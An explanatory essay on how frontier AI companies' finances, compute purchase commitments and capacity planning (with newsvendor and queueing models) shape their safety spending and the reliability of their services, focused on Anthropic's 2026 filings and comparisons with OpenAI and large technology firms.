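# How AI companies' finances affect their safety work and the reliability of their services

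## How AI companies earn, spend and raise money

A frontier lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Frontier labs sell access to their models and spend very large sums on computing, often before they know what a new model will earn. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which can fund AI from its search and advertising profits. Anthropic and OpenAI are independent labs, which means AI models are their main business and they have no older, profitable business to fund them. All frontier labs decide how much capacity to keep ready for customers, how thoroughly to test a model before releasing it, and when to hold one back.

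The idea that a company's finances affect those decisions combines three separate claims. The first is that richer companies run more reliable services, because they can rent more chips and keep some spare for busy hours. The second is that richer companies invest more in safety. Safety investment means the money, staff and compute a company puts into making models safe, plus the revenue it gives up by delaying or restricting them. The revenue given up can be substantial. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research firm Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7bn to $2.3bn, although breaches of commercial terms need not involve safety. The third claim is that the source of a company's money affects the risks it takes. Two companies with the same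 amount in the bank may take different risks if one got it from customers and the other from lenders or shareholders who expect a quick return.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A well-funded lab might buy enough chips to keep its service running at peak demand but spend nothing extra on safety, while a lab short of money might strictly limit usage and still refuse to release a dangerous model. So even if well-funded labs had fewer outages, we could infer very little from that about how they test their models.

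### What a lab sells and what it buys

Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that a lab uses for training, research and inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. A lab pays for training before the model has earned anything, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has called this upfront cost "really big", R&D World reported. Inference costs come as customers use the model, since every question occupies some chips, but each question usually brings in some revenue too.

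Labs charge for inference mainly in two ways. Businesses and programmers tend to pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model, for instance, costs $4 per million tokens a customer sends and $20 per million the model writes. Individuals tend to pay a flat subscription, which at Anthropic costs $20 to $200 a month. According to Sacra, usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions the other 21%. The two payment methods give a lab different incentives, because customers who pay by the token are billed for any extra use, while subscribers who use more within their plan's allowance pay the same and cost more to serve.

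A lab can rent compute for a short period at a high price, or sign a purchase commitment, a contract to pay for future compute, often whether or not the lab uses it. Anthropic had disclosed about $895bn of purchase and lease commitments by early November 2026. Almost none of that appears in its income statement yet, because a commitment generally becomes an expense only as the capacity arrives.

News reports often quote "annualised" revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Sacra estimated Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80bn at the end of October 2026, while Anthropic recorded $33.2bn in revenue in the nine months to September. Both figures can be right for a company growing this fast, but only the recorded revenue has already been available to spend.

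### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Anthropic has published more financial figures than its rivals because it filed a prospectus, the document a company gives the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The first version, filed in October 2026, covered the year to the end of June. A week later, Anthropic added its results for July to September, which Nolan (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

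Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose to $17.0bn, from $11.6bn in the previous quarter and $1.4bn a year earlier. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced the increase by about $600m.

Total operating expenses were $17.5bn. Compute and infrastructure for training, research and inference cost $9.9bn, or 58% of revenue, by Sacra's figures. All other operating expenses came to about $7.7bn, including $2bn for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

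Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m in the quarter. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after all running costs (including research and training), was about minus 3%. In the previous quarter, it made an operating profit of $974m, a margin of about 8%.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which excludes pay in shares and the non-cash charitable charges. On that measure it made about $2.5bn, a margin of 15%, down from 19% the quarter before. Adjusted figures generally call for some caution, because a company chooses what to exclude, and pay in shares is a real cost to existing shareholders even though no cash changes hands. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs it much more than compute under multi-year ones. But the $2bn donation charge alone is more than three times the size of the loss. The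 fall in the adjusted margin is therefore better evidence that compute had become more expensive, because that margin excludes donations. Sacra puts the higher-cost short-term compute at $5bn, about half of the quarter's compute bill.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3bn, of which $21.9bn was a non-operating charge from revaluing convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar instruments. When a company's estimated worth rises, the shares it will have to hand over are worth more, and the accounts record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. In the first half of 2026, the same kind of charge produced most of a net loss of about $80bn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the first filing, dismissed that loss as a by-product of the rising share price, which seems right. The net loss is therefore almost useless for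 judging whether Anthropic can pay for more chips or more safety researchers.

Cash flow is more informative. Operating cash flow is roughly what a company receives from customers minus what it pays suppliers and staff. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's at $3.9bn for the first half of the year, and Sacra puts it at $6.6bn for the first nine months, which leaves about $2.7bn for the third quarter. Depending on the measure, Anthropic's result for that quarter was a net loss of $23.3bn, an operating loss of $0.6bn, an adjusted profit of $2.5bn or an operating cash inflow of about $2.7bn.

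At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6bn of liquidity (money it could use at short notice). About $132bn was cash and short-term investments, and the other $14.8bn was unused credit, which it would have to repay if it drew on it. Hardly any of the total came from customers. A funding round in May 2026 brought in $65bn, roughly ten times what the business generated in nine months. Anthropic (2026) announced that its November 2026 share offering then added about $91.6bn, and a private sale of shares to suppliers and partners another $26.0bn, both before fees.

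How long the cash inflow will last is disputed. Anthropic has so far rented most of its compute, and it spent only $482m on buildings and equipment in the first half of the year. It is now starting to buy chips itself for data centres that other firms operate. Zitron (2026), in *Exit Liquidity*, a sharply critical newsletter, argued that Anthropic would never look better than it did in the second quarter. He cited the economist Paul Kedrosky, who expects the business to become far more "capex intensive", meaning that it will need heavy up-front spending on equipment. The third-quarter results, published five days later, partly support this argument, as revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. But the fall came largely from expensive short-term rental, and Anthropic says its own long-term capacity will be cheaper once it comes online. If so, the adjusted margin could recover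 even while equipment purchases use up the company's cash, because the company pays for chips up front but its accounts spread the cost over the years they are used.

### Why "thin margins" can mean two different things

People who say that AI companies have thin margins may mean that each answer barely pays for itself or that the company as a whole barely breaks even. Serving margin, which accountants call gross margin, measures the first. It is the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of serving customers. Operating margin measures the finances of the company as a whole.

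Suppose a lab spends $2bn training a model in one year. The next year it sells $5bn of access to that model at a serving margin of 80%, which leaves $4bn, and spends $6bn training a successor. The old model has earned back twice its training cost, but the company has lost $2bn that year before any other expenses. An optimist would say that every model makes money and the loss comes only from growth. A pessimist would say that the lab can't stop training because its customers would move to a rival with a better model, so the next training run is as much a cost of staying in business as electricity is. Much of the argument about AI profits is over which of these views is right. That depends on how quickly customers leave a lab whose models have fallen behind, which no accounting rule can settle.

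Published figures for Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 conflict. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $2.4bn on serving tokens to customers and another $9.7bn on computing and infrastructure for research and development. But *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts all compute and infrastructure expense for the half-year at $8.945bn, and subtracting the third quarter from Sacra's nine-month total gives the same number. The $9.7bn is larger than that entire expense, so it cannot be compute alone. It may well be Anthropic's total research and development expense, including researchers' pay, although that is a guess.

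The $2.4bn figure for serving customers is better supported. On revenue of $16.3bn, it implies a serving margin of 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If the whole $2.4bn was spent on compute, about $6.5bn of compute went to training, research and other uses that half-year, nearly three times as much as went to serving customers.

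Anthropic's margin for the first half of 2026 therefore depends on which costs are counted. The company kept 85% of its revenue after the direct cost of serving customers, and 45% after all compute, including training and research. Its operating margin was 10% on an adjusted basis and about minus 4% without the adjustments. These differences probably partly explain why outside estimates have varied so much. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview from before the filing, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook estimated Anthropic's margin at 44% and said it had to reach 70%. The 44% estimate is close to the margin after all compute, though the analyst may have calculated it differently. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in May that the margin on inference alone had risen from 38% to more than 70%, as R&D World reported.

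Anthropic's serving margin also rose very quickly. Kahn reported that the cost of serving customers rose 135% over the year while revenue rose about fourteenfold. This implies a cost of about $1bn in the first half of 2025, on revenue of $1.2bn, which is a serving margin of little more than a tenth. Revenue barely covered the cost of serving customers then, but far exceeded it by mid-2026.

A lab that keeps 85 cents of each dollar it earns from serving customers has little reason to turn paying users away to save money. If it does limit them, the more likely cause is a shortage of chips or a decision to use the chips for research. The 85% is an average, though, and the lab would keep less from an extra customer served on expensive short-term compute and might keep nothing from a heavy subscriber. Safety work needs researchers and research compute, so it mostly competes with the training of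 new models for the money left after customers have been served. A high serving margin leaves more money for both, but each company decides how to divide it, and income statements don't show the split.

### OpenAI and the large technology companies

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13bn by most reports, nearly three times the $4.6bn that Sacra gives for Anthropic, the other independent lab. Revenue alone does not show how much of its spending a lab can cover.

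Comparing one lab's 2025 figures with another's 2026 figures would also be a mistake, because AI companies' finances can change a great deal in a few months. By Tully's account, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 two quarters later.

Reports of a lab's losses can differ widely because one may give the operating loss and another the net loss. Anthropic had an operating loss of $0.6bn and a net loss of $23.3bn for the same three months. Any company that raises money through instruments that convert into shares, including OpenAI, can show a similar gap when its valuation rises. The operating loss is the better guide to how long a lab can keep paying for compute and staff, although it also includes some costs that use no cash, such as pay in shares.

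The large technology companies are in a much stronger financial position. In its last full financial year Alphabet made a net profit of $132bn on revenue of $403bn, and Microsoft made $133.7bn in the year to June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Alphabet's profit, which already accounts for the running costs of its own AI research, comes to about $11bn a month. That is more than the $6.6bn of cash that Anthropic's operations generated in the first nine months of 2026.

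However, a company can report record profits while its cash shrinks, because it pays for a data centre during construction but charges the cost against profit over several years. Even the richest companies can therefore need outside money. In October 2026 Meta announced plans to raise nearly $100bn by selling shares. Zitron took this as another sign of strain, but it could equally mean that Meta saw more worth building than its profits could cover. Either way, the difference between an independent lab and a large technology company is one of degree. Alphabet or Microsoft can absorb several bad years in AI without raising money, while an independent lab that spends more than it earns has to keep persuading investors to fund it.

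The table gives the main results in billions of dollars. Alphabet stands in for the large technology companies.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 16.3 | −0.7 | −80.7 |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −23.3 |
| Alphabet, last full financial year | 403 | – | +132 |

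## Buying computing capacity before demand is known

A frontier lab has to order most of its compute long before it knows how many customers will want to use it. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). In that time someone has to find a site, connect it to the power grid, construct a building and install the chips. Demand can change enormously meanwhile. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, so an order that seemed too large when the company placed it could be too small by the time the compute is available.

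A lab that orders too little computing capacity has to turn customers away or limit their usage, and some of them will go to a rival. If it orders too much, it pays for chips that bring in no revenue, and if the excess is large enough, it becomes insolvent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed this choice with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10bn at the start of that year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100bn at the end of 2026 and $1tn at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory order $1tn of compute a year to match. But if it placed that order and revenue came to $800bn, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". A single year of fivefold instead of tenfold growth would also bankrupt the company. Amodei therefore planned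 for revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepted some risk that Anthropic could not serve everyone who wanted its models.

Amodei's point holds even with more realistic numbers, at least for a company without large cash reserves. The example is harsher than Anthropic's real position because it assumes that compute uses up all expected revenue. In the third quarter, compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, revenue could fall 42% short of the forecast and still cover the compute bill, though nothing else. If the company planned for tenfold growth and grew only fivefold, revenue would fall 50% short, which is too little to cover compute.

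### The stocking formula

The standard model for decisions like this in operations research is the newsvendor model, named after a newspaper seller who must choose each morning how many copies to buy and can't sell the leftovers the next day.

Let p be the revenue from each unit sold, c the cost of each unit ordered, and s the value of a unit that goes unused. Suppose a lab is considering one more unit of capacity. If customers turn out to want it, the lab gains p − c. If they don't, the lab loses c − s. It pays to keep adding units until the expected gain from the last one equals the expected loss. If F is the probability that capacity covers all of demand, then the last unit sits idle with probability F and earns money with probability 1 − F, so the balance is

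(1 − F)(p − c) = F(c − s)

which rearranges to

F = (p − c) / (p − s).

Consider a lab that buys capacity for 1 per unit and sells it for 2. If unused capacity is worthless, F is 1/2, so the lab should order enough to cover demand half the time. If it can resell unused capacity for 0.8, F is 1/1.2, or 83%. When demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150 units, the best order is 100 units in the first case and 133 in the second. With the same customers, price and cost, the lab that can resell holds a third more capacity and runs short about 17% of the time instead of 50%.

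Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft may keep more spare capacity than a lab that rents from them, because they can rent idle chips to other customers or use them for their own products. A lab has no established business selling computing capacity. The cloud companies' advantage would shrink if demand for AI fell everywhere at once, since every owner would be trying to rent out chips at the same time and their resale value would drop.

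When unused capacity is worthless, F equals (p − c)/p, which is the serving margin if compute is the only direct cost of serving customers. Anthropic's serving margin was 85% in the first half of 2026, so on this simple model it should have aimed to cover demand about 85% of the time. A year earlier its margin was thin, so by the same reasoning it should have ordered capacity very cautiously. The model suggests that labs with high serving margins should be willing to pay for substantial idle capacity, even if extra customers bring in less than the average one.

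### Bankruptcy, research and short-term rental

The newsvendor model maximises average profit, which suits a newspaper seller who can make up for a bad day tomorrow, but not a lab that could go bankrupt before it recovers its losses. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which demand should beat about nine times in ten (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). This is meant to ensure the company can still pay its bills if growth disappoints.

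A lab can buy more compute than it would need in the bad scenario and still survive that scenario. Suppose demand in the bad scenario is 100 units, again with a price of 2 and a cost of 1. Revenue would be 200, enough to pay for 200 units of capacity. If typical demand is 150 units, the lab can safely order 150. But if typical demand is 400, the lab can order only 200 plus whatever its cash reserves can cover, because an order of 400 would bankrupt it in the bad scenario. The risk of bankruptcy therefore leads a lab to order less when the range of possible demand is wide compared with its margin, as it is for a company that might grow fivefold or tenfold. Amodei described Anthropic's margins as "the buffer between buying too much and buying too little".

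A company's finances plausibly affect the reliability of its service by limiting how much computing capacity it can risk buying. If two labs had the same forecasts and prices, the one with more cash, or with a parent company that had other profits, would order more because it could survive a larger overestimate of demand.

Labs can also use idle chips for research, whereas a newspaper seller has no use for old newspapers. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which a lab spends $100bn a year on compute. Half serves customers, who pay $150bn, and half goes to training, so the lab earns a $50bn profit. If customers want less than expected, more of the compute goes to research and the profit shrinks or disappears. At the same prices, demand of $90bn would use only $30bn of compute, so the lab would have $70bn of compute for research and lose $10bn. Demand of $210bn would use $70bn of compute,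 so the lab would have $30bn for research and make a profit of $110bn. On this view, a lab's profit in a given year depends mostly on how far it underestimated demand.

A lab can use unsold capacity for research, so it makes sense to order more than if that capacity would sit idle. But each additional chip used for research adds less. Amodei said that returns to research compute diminish, so raising research's share of total compute from 50% to 70% would improve the next model only a little. Spare chips might also produce a better model that earns money later, but they do little for a company that is about to miss a payment to its suppliers.

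When demand is higher than expected, serving customers takes compute away from research, including safety research. Unless managers protect the safety researchers' share, a lab could therefore have its most profitable quarter when those researchers are most short of compute.

A lab that runs short may be able to rent more compute at short notice for a higher price. Ordering too little then costs it the extra price rather than a lost sale. If short-term compute costs e per unit, and e is less than p, the formula becomes F = (e − c)/(e − s). With a long-term cost of 1, a short-term cost of 1.5 and worthless leftovers, F falls from 50% to 33%. A lab that can count on short-term rental should therefore sign smaller long-term contracts and rent more when necessary. In a general shortage, though, there may be no chips to rent.

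### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough compute for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for tenfold revenue growth in a year. Revenue then grew at least that fast. Tenfold annual growth from $10bn would have brought annualised revenue to about $68bn by the end of October 2026, and Sacra's estimate for that date was $80bn. Amodei's account therefore implies that Anthropic was likely to run short of compute. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs in the past.

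Anthropic filled some of the gap with $5.0bn of short-term compute, which hurt its third-quarter results. It has not published how much extra it paid for this, but we can make a rough estimate. If revenue per dollar of compute had stayed at the second quarter's $2.08, the third quarter's revenue would have required about $8.2bn of compute, but Anthropic spent $9.9bn. If the $1.7bn difference was all due to higher prices, the short-term compute cost about 50% more than the same capacity would have under long-term contracts. The true premium may be higher, since the company says efficiency improvements offset part of the effect, or lower if some of the extra compute went to research and brought in no revenue.

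Much of this compute may have come from SpaceX, which owns large numbers of Nvidia chips. SpaceX earned $5.03bn in the third quarter from a customer it does not name, and Bloomberg reported that the customer is Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that this figure closely matches Anthropic's $5.0bn of short-term compute, but that neither company's filing connects the two.

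Anthropic paid an expensive premium of $1.7bn in one quarter, but it could sell the capacity it bought at a profit. Ordering too much could cost far more. Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $18bn a quarter on compute and infrastructure in the year after September 2026, and it must pay a large part of that even if customers leave.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6bn at the end of 2025 to about $265.6bn at the end of June 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, and its leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2bn to $321.4bn. The company disclosed a total of $895bn in an amendment in early November and $900.9bn in another amendment eight days later. Other published totals are lower, mostly because they leave out leases or deals signed after June.

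Some of the contracts bind Anthropic much more firmly than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to the three cloud companies. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) covers the SpaceX agreements and the terms for leaving the cloud companies. The last row of the table comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

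| Supplier | Amount | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 – July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 – April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 – June 2033 | A serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
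| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Leases for Anthropic's own infrastructure | $125.2bn | Five-year leases | – |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It also expects to spend $125bn to $150bn between 2028 and 2031 on further capacity using TPUs, Google's own AI chips, but leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments.

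The SpaceX agreements are much less binding. Anthropic's spending under them should reach about $3.1bn a month in December 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic could leave both by the end of May 2027. Six months at that rate would cost under $19bn, a small part of the $120.5bn maximum. However, SpaceX can also leave on 90 days' notice. Since new capacity takes 12 to 18 months to arrange, Anthropic could lose a large share of its compute long before it had a replacement.

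Anthropic is trying to make fewer decisions in advance with its own dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners provide the sites, power and buildings and run the data centres. Anthropic secures the buildings early and orders most of the chips later, when it has a better idea of demand. Each building can take whichever chips are the best value when it is ready, and Anthropic has written software that spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The company intends this capacity to replace its short-term compute, Nolan reported.

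In the stocking formula, waiting to order the chips narrows the range of demand the lab has to guess at. But some of the power and data centre agreements last 20 years, and under some of them Anthropic pays for fuel with no cap on the cost. The equipment leases last only five years, so if demand fell in the 2030s, Anthropic could let them expire and still owe money for power it no longer needed.

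Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic itself has. Kahn reported that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8bn of revenue under contract for services it had yet to deliver. Its purchase commitments were about 25 times as large. It has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. These contracts shift some of the risk to customers, but Anthropic gives up revenue by charging less.

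So far customers have shown little sign of leaving. By September 2026, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, according to prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is strong evidence of demand during a boom, but we can't infer from it how quickly the same customers would cut back in a recession or after a rival released a better model.

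Anthropic can comfortably cover its near-term commitments. About $70.7bn falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and the company had about twice that in liquidity at the start of the period, before it sold shares in November. Later commitments look harder to meet. EconoTimes puts the total up to the end of 2030 at $451.6bn, which leaves an average of about $117bn a year from October 2027 onwards. That is 1.7 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, so the company needs to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered.

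Anthropic may not owe the full $895bn. About $213.8bn of it can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as a supplier obtaining finance or permits, and nearly all of that portion falls due after September 2027. This gives Anthropic some protection if demand is lower than expected, but some of the conditions are outside its control, and it could be short of compute in a boom if they aren't met.

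### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has signed contracts on a similar scale. In November 2026, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4bn of signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5bn for Anthropic, with each contract at its full stated value. OpenAI's include about $300bn with Oracle and $250bn with Microsoft. Amazon's contracts with the two labs total $248bn, which implies about $138bn from OpenAI if the count uses Anthropic's $110bn minimum.

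In June, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had about $665bn of purchase commitments, mostly for compute, and no debt, citing financial statements reviewed by the news site The Information. OpenAI's capital spending was only $46m in a quarter. Because a commitment to buy compute can be as hard to escape as a loan, looking only at the company's debt and equipment could give a misleading impression of caution.

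OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600bn on compute, and a presentation in July raised this to $856bn, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. These planned amounts may include compute that OpenAI has not yet contracted for, but an increase of more than 40% in five months shows how uncertain the forecasts behind such orders are.

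Amodei suggested to Patel that some rival companies had "not written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand the risks they were taking, but he did not name them or offer evidence. He also said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors. By November, however, AIStockWire's count put Anthropic's signed contracts within about 10% of OpenAI's, so the company no longer stands out for committing less. Anthropic may well have planned more carefully, and its revenue grew fast enough to justify much larger orders.

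AIStockWire marks $441.7bn of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and none of OpenAI's. But most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, because the company has not issued a public prospectus, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has more or less freedom than Anthropic to leave its contracts.

### Falling prices and long contracts

A long contract fixes what a lab pays for compute but not what it can charge customers. AI companies regularly cut prices, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to. So far, price cuts and discounts have had a small effect, reducing Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600m, or about 3%.

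A chip can stay as profitable when token prices fall, because better software and models let it do more work. If the price per token halves while the number of tokens a chip produces doubles, the chip earns the same as before. But revenue per chip falls if prices drop faster than efficiency improves. Suppose prices halve each year but each chip produces only 50% more tokens. Revenue per chip then falls by a quarter every year. A chip that earns 2 times its fixed annual rent in the first year would earn 1.5 times the rent in the second, 1.13 in the third, 0.84 in the fourth and 0.63 in the fifth. The lab would lose money on the chip in the last two years of a five-year lease.

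In this illustration, the chip would still earn 6.1 over the whole lease against a cost of 5, but a lab that had expected steady prices would have counted on 10. Anthropic's compute costs have instead fallen relative to its revenue, from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. According to Zinner, the prospectus attributes this to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity the company had already committed to. If revenue per chip began to fall, those fixed costs would take up a larger share of revenue.

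### Shortages that money did not prevent

Even the richest companies have run short of compute, which suggests that a shortage of money isn't the main reason labs run out. On Microsoft's earnings call in October 2025, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company expected to be short of capacity until at least June 2026. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors the same week that she expected supply to stay tight through 2026. Microsoft was still having trouble in late October 2026, when it told investors that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned, as Sean reported.

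Microsoft's profits were so large that it could hardly have been short of money. Some of its shortage of computing capacity may have come from cautious orders in earlier years, which a forecasting error could explain as easily as a lack of chips. But late deliveries are a different problem, because Microsoft had already ordered that capacity. Amodei similarly said that the world couldn't produce enough compute to fill the largest orders he could imagine for 2027.

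Capacity that a company has under contract may also not yet be "actually powered, permitted and online", as a PitchBook analyst told Morningstar. Local opposition, slow grid connections and construction delays can hold up a data centre that a lab has already agreed to pay for. The analyst expected Anthropic to respond to such delays by limiting usage, putting off new customers or buying more expensive compute elsewhere. Having more money makes only the last of these easier, and the lab must still find a supplier with chips to spare.

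Independent labs have a further disadvantage because their suppliers are also their competitors. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". A cloud company that sells its own AI models has an obvious reason to put its own needs first in a shortage, although its contracts may limit its ability to do so.

A lab with plenty of cash could still run short of computing capacity if a supplier can't get a loan. Many of the companies that build data centres borrow heavily to buy chips, and Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may receive its compute late, at a higher price or not at all if these companies can't get financing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the data centre company Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money for Anthropic's capacity, and $34.9bn of Anthropic's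 commitment to another supplier, Lambda, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.

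## Outages, usage limits and weaker answers when capacity is short

When customers send more requests than a lab's chips can handle, the lab has to delay some requests, reject some or use less computing power on each. Customers can easily notice some of these measures but can hardly detect others.

| Response to a shortage | Effect on the customer | Can the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Queue requests | Answers start later | Yes, but the reason is unclear |
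| Refuse requests | An error message | Yes |
| Cap usage | The allowance runs out sooner | Yes |
| Raise prices | A higher bill | Yes |
| Batch more requests together | Text appears more slowly | As a delay like any other |
| Shorten the model's reasoning | Faster but sometimes worse answers | Only if the company shows the setting |
| Compress the model | Slightly worse answers, on some questions | Rarely |
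| Route users to a smaller model | Worse answers to hard questions | Only if the company labels the model |

Batching saves computing because a chip has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, each time it generates a token. Generating the next token for 50 customers at once means reading the weights once instead of 50 times. The chip produces much more text in total, but each customer's text usually arrives more slowly. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits. Using 8 bits per weight instead of 16 halves the memory the model needs, so the same chips can serve more people. Careful compression does little harm to the answers to most questions, which is partly why customers find it hard to detect.

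A lab's pricing affects how it would prefer to respond to a capacity shortage. Shortening the model's reasoning reduces revenue from customers who pay by the token, unless others are waiting for the same chips. With subscribers, who pay a fixed fee, it saves the lab money as long as they don't cancel. If labs do make hidden cuts to reasoning, we should expect them mainly in subscriptions.

### Why service gets worse so suddenly

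The simplest model of a queue has one server that handles requests in order. Requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to process. The average time from a request's arrival to its completion is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both quantities in requests per second. If the server can handle 100 requests a second, the average time is 0.05 seconds when 80 arrive each second, 0.2 seconds when 95 arrive and 1 second when 99 arrive. Between 80% and 99% load, traffic grows by about a quarter and the average time grows twentyfold.

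Delays rise steeply near full load because requests come in bursts. A server with plenty of spare capacity clears each burst quickly, while a nearly full one is still working through the first burst when the next arrives. If requests arrive faster than the server can handle them, the queue grows until customers give up. Real AI services use thousands of chips and refuse some requests, so their delays differ from those of a single server, but the same steep rise occurs in almost any queue.

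Spare capacity also helps a service recover faster from faults unrelated to capacity. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second, and a software error stops it for one minute while customers wait for their answers. At 80% load, 4,800 requests pile up, and the server can clear 20 of them a second while keeping up with new ones, so it recovers in 4 minutes. At 95% load, 5,700 pile up and it can clear only 5 a second, so recovery takes 19 minutes. The same error therefore does much more harm at a company short of chips. Recovery takes even longer if customers' software keeps resending failed requests.

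Larger services can run closer to full. A server that can handle 1,000 requests a second has an average response time of 0.2 seconds at 99.5% load, the same as the smaller server at 95%. A large provider therefore needs a smaller share of its chips in reserve, whether or not it is profitable.

### Comparing uptime

Uptime is the share of time a service works. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026) publish it on their status pages for their chat services and their APIs, which let other companies' software use the models. The table includes Anthropic's April figures from Remote OpenClaw's *Is Claude down?* (2026), June figures from Anthropic and a later set from OpenAI.

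| Company and period | Chat service | API |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 90 days to 16 April 2026 | 98.73% | 98.94% |
| Anthropic, 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 99.17% |
| Anthropic, 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 99.46% |
| OpenAI, December 2025 – March 2026 | 99.91% | 99.99% |
| OpenAI, as shown in early September 2026 | 99.26% | 99.97% |

In the 90 days to mid-April, claude.ai, the chat service for Anthropic's Claude models, was down for about 27 hours. OpenAI's figure of 99.91% uptime for ChatGPT would mean about 2 hours of downtime over 90 days, though it covers a period that began and ended earlier. By late August, Anthropic's downtime had roughly halved, to 14 hours.

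The uptime figures for ChatGPT in September (99.26%) and Claude in August (99.36%) measure different things, so they don't show that ChatGPT was less reliable. OpenAI's figure covers 16 features and is lower than the figure for any one of them, so it seems to count any time when at least one feature was down as downtime. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations worked 99.95% of the time, which is about one hour of downtime in 90 days.

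Companies also have to decide how to count partial failures. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes a June incident in which about 10% of requests to the affected models failed over almost two hours. A company could reasonably count that as two hours of downtime or, because only a tenth of requests failed, as 12 minutes.

Comparing hours with an open incident, instead of uptime, can reverse the ranking. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) reports about 570 such hours for Anthropic's chat service between April and late October 2026. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) reports about 936 for OpenAI's API, even though OpenAI reported almost perfect uptime for it. An incident can stay open for days while affecting only a few requests, so these hours are a poor measure of how often customers got an answer.

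Google's Gemini is harder to compare. IsDown, a service that tracks status pages, found 20 official incidents at Anthropic in December 2025, 22 at OpenAI and none for Gemini. But IsDown's *OpenAI ChatGPT vs Claude* cautions that a service may report more incidents because it is more open. Gemini may have had no problems, or Google may not have posted them.

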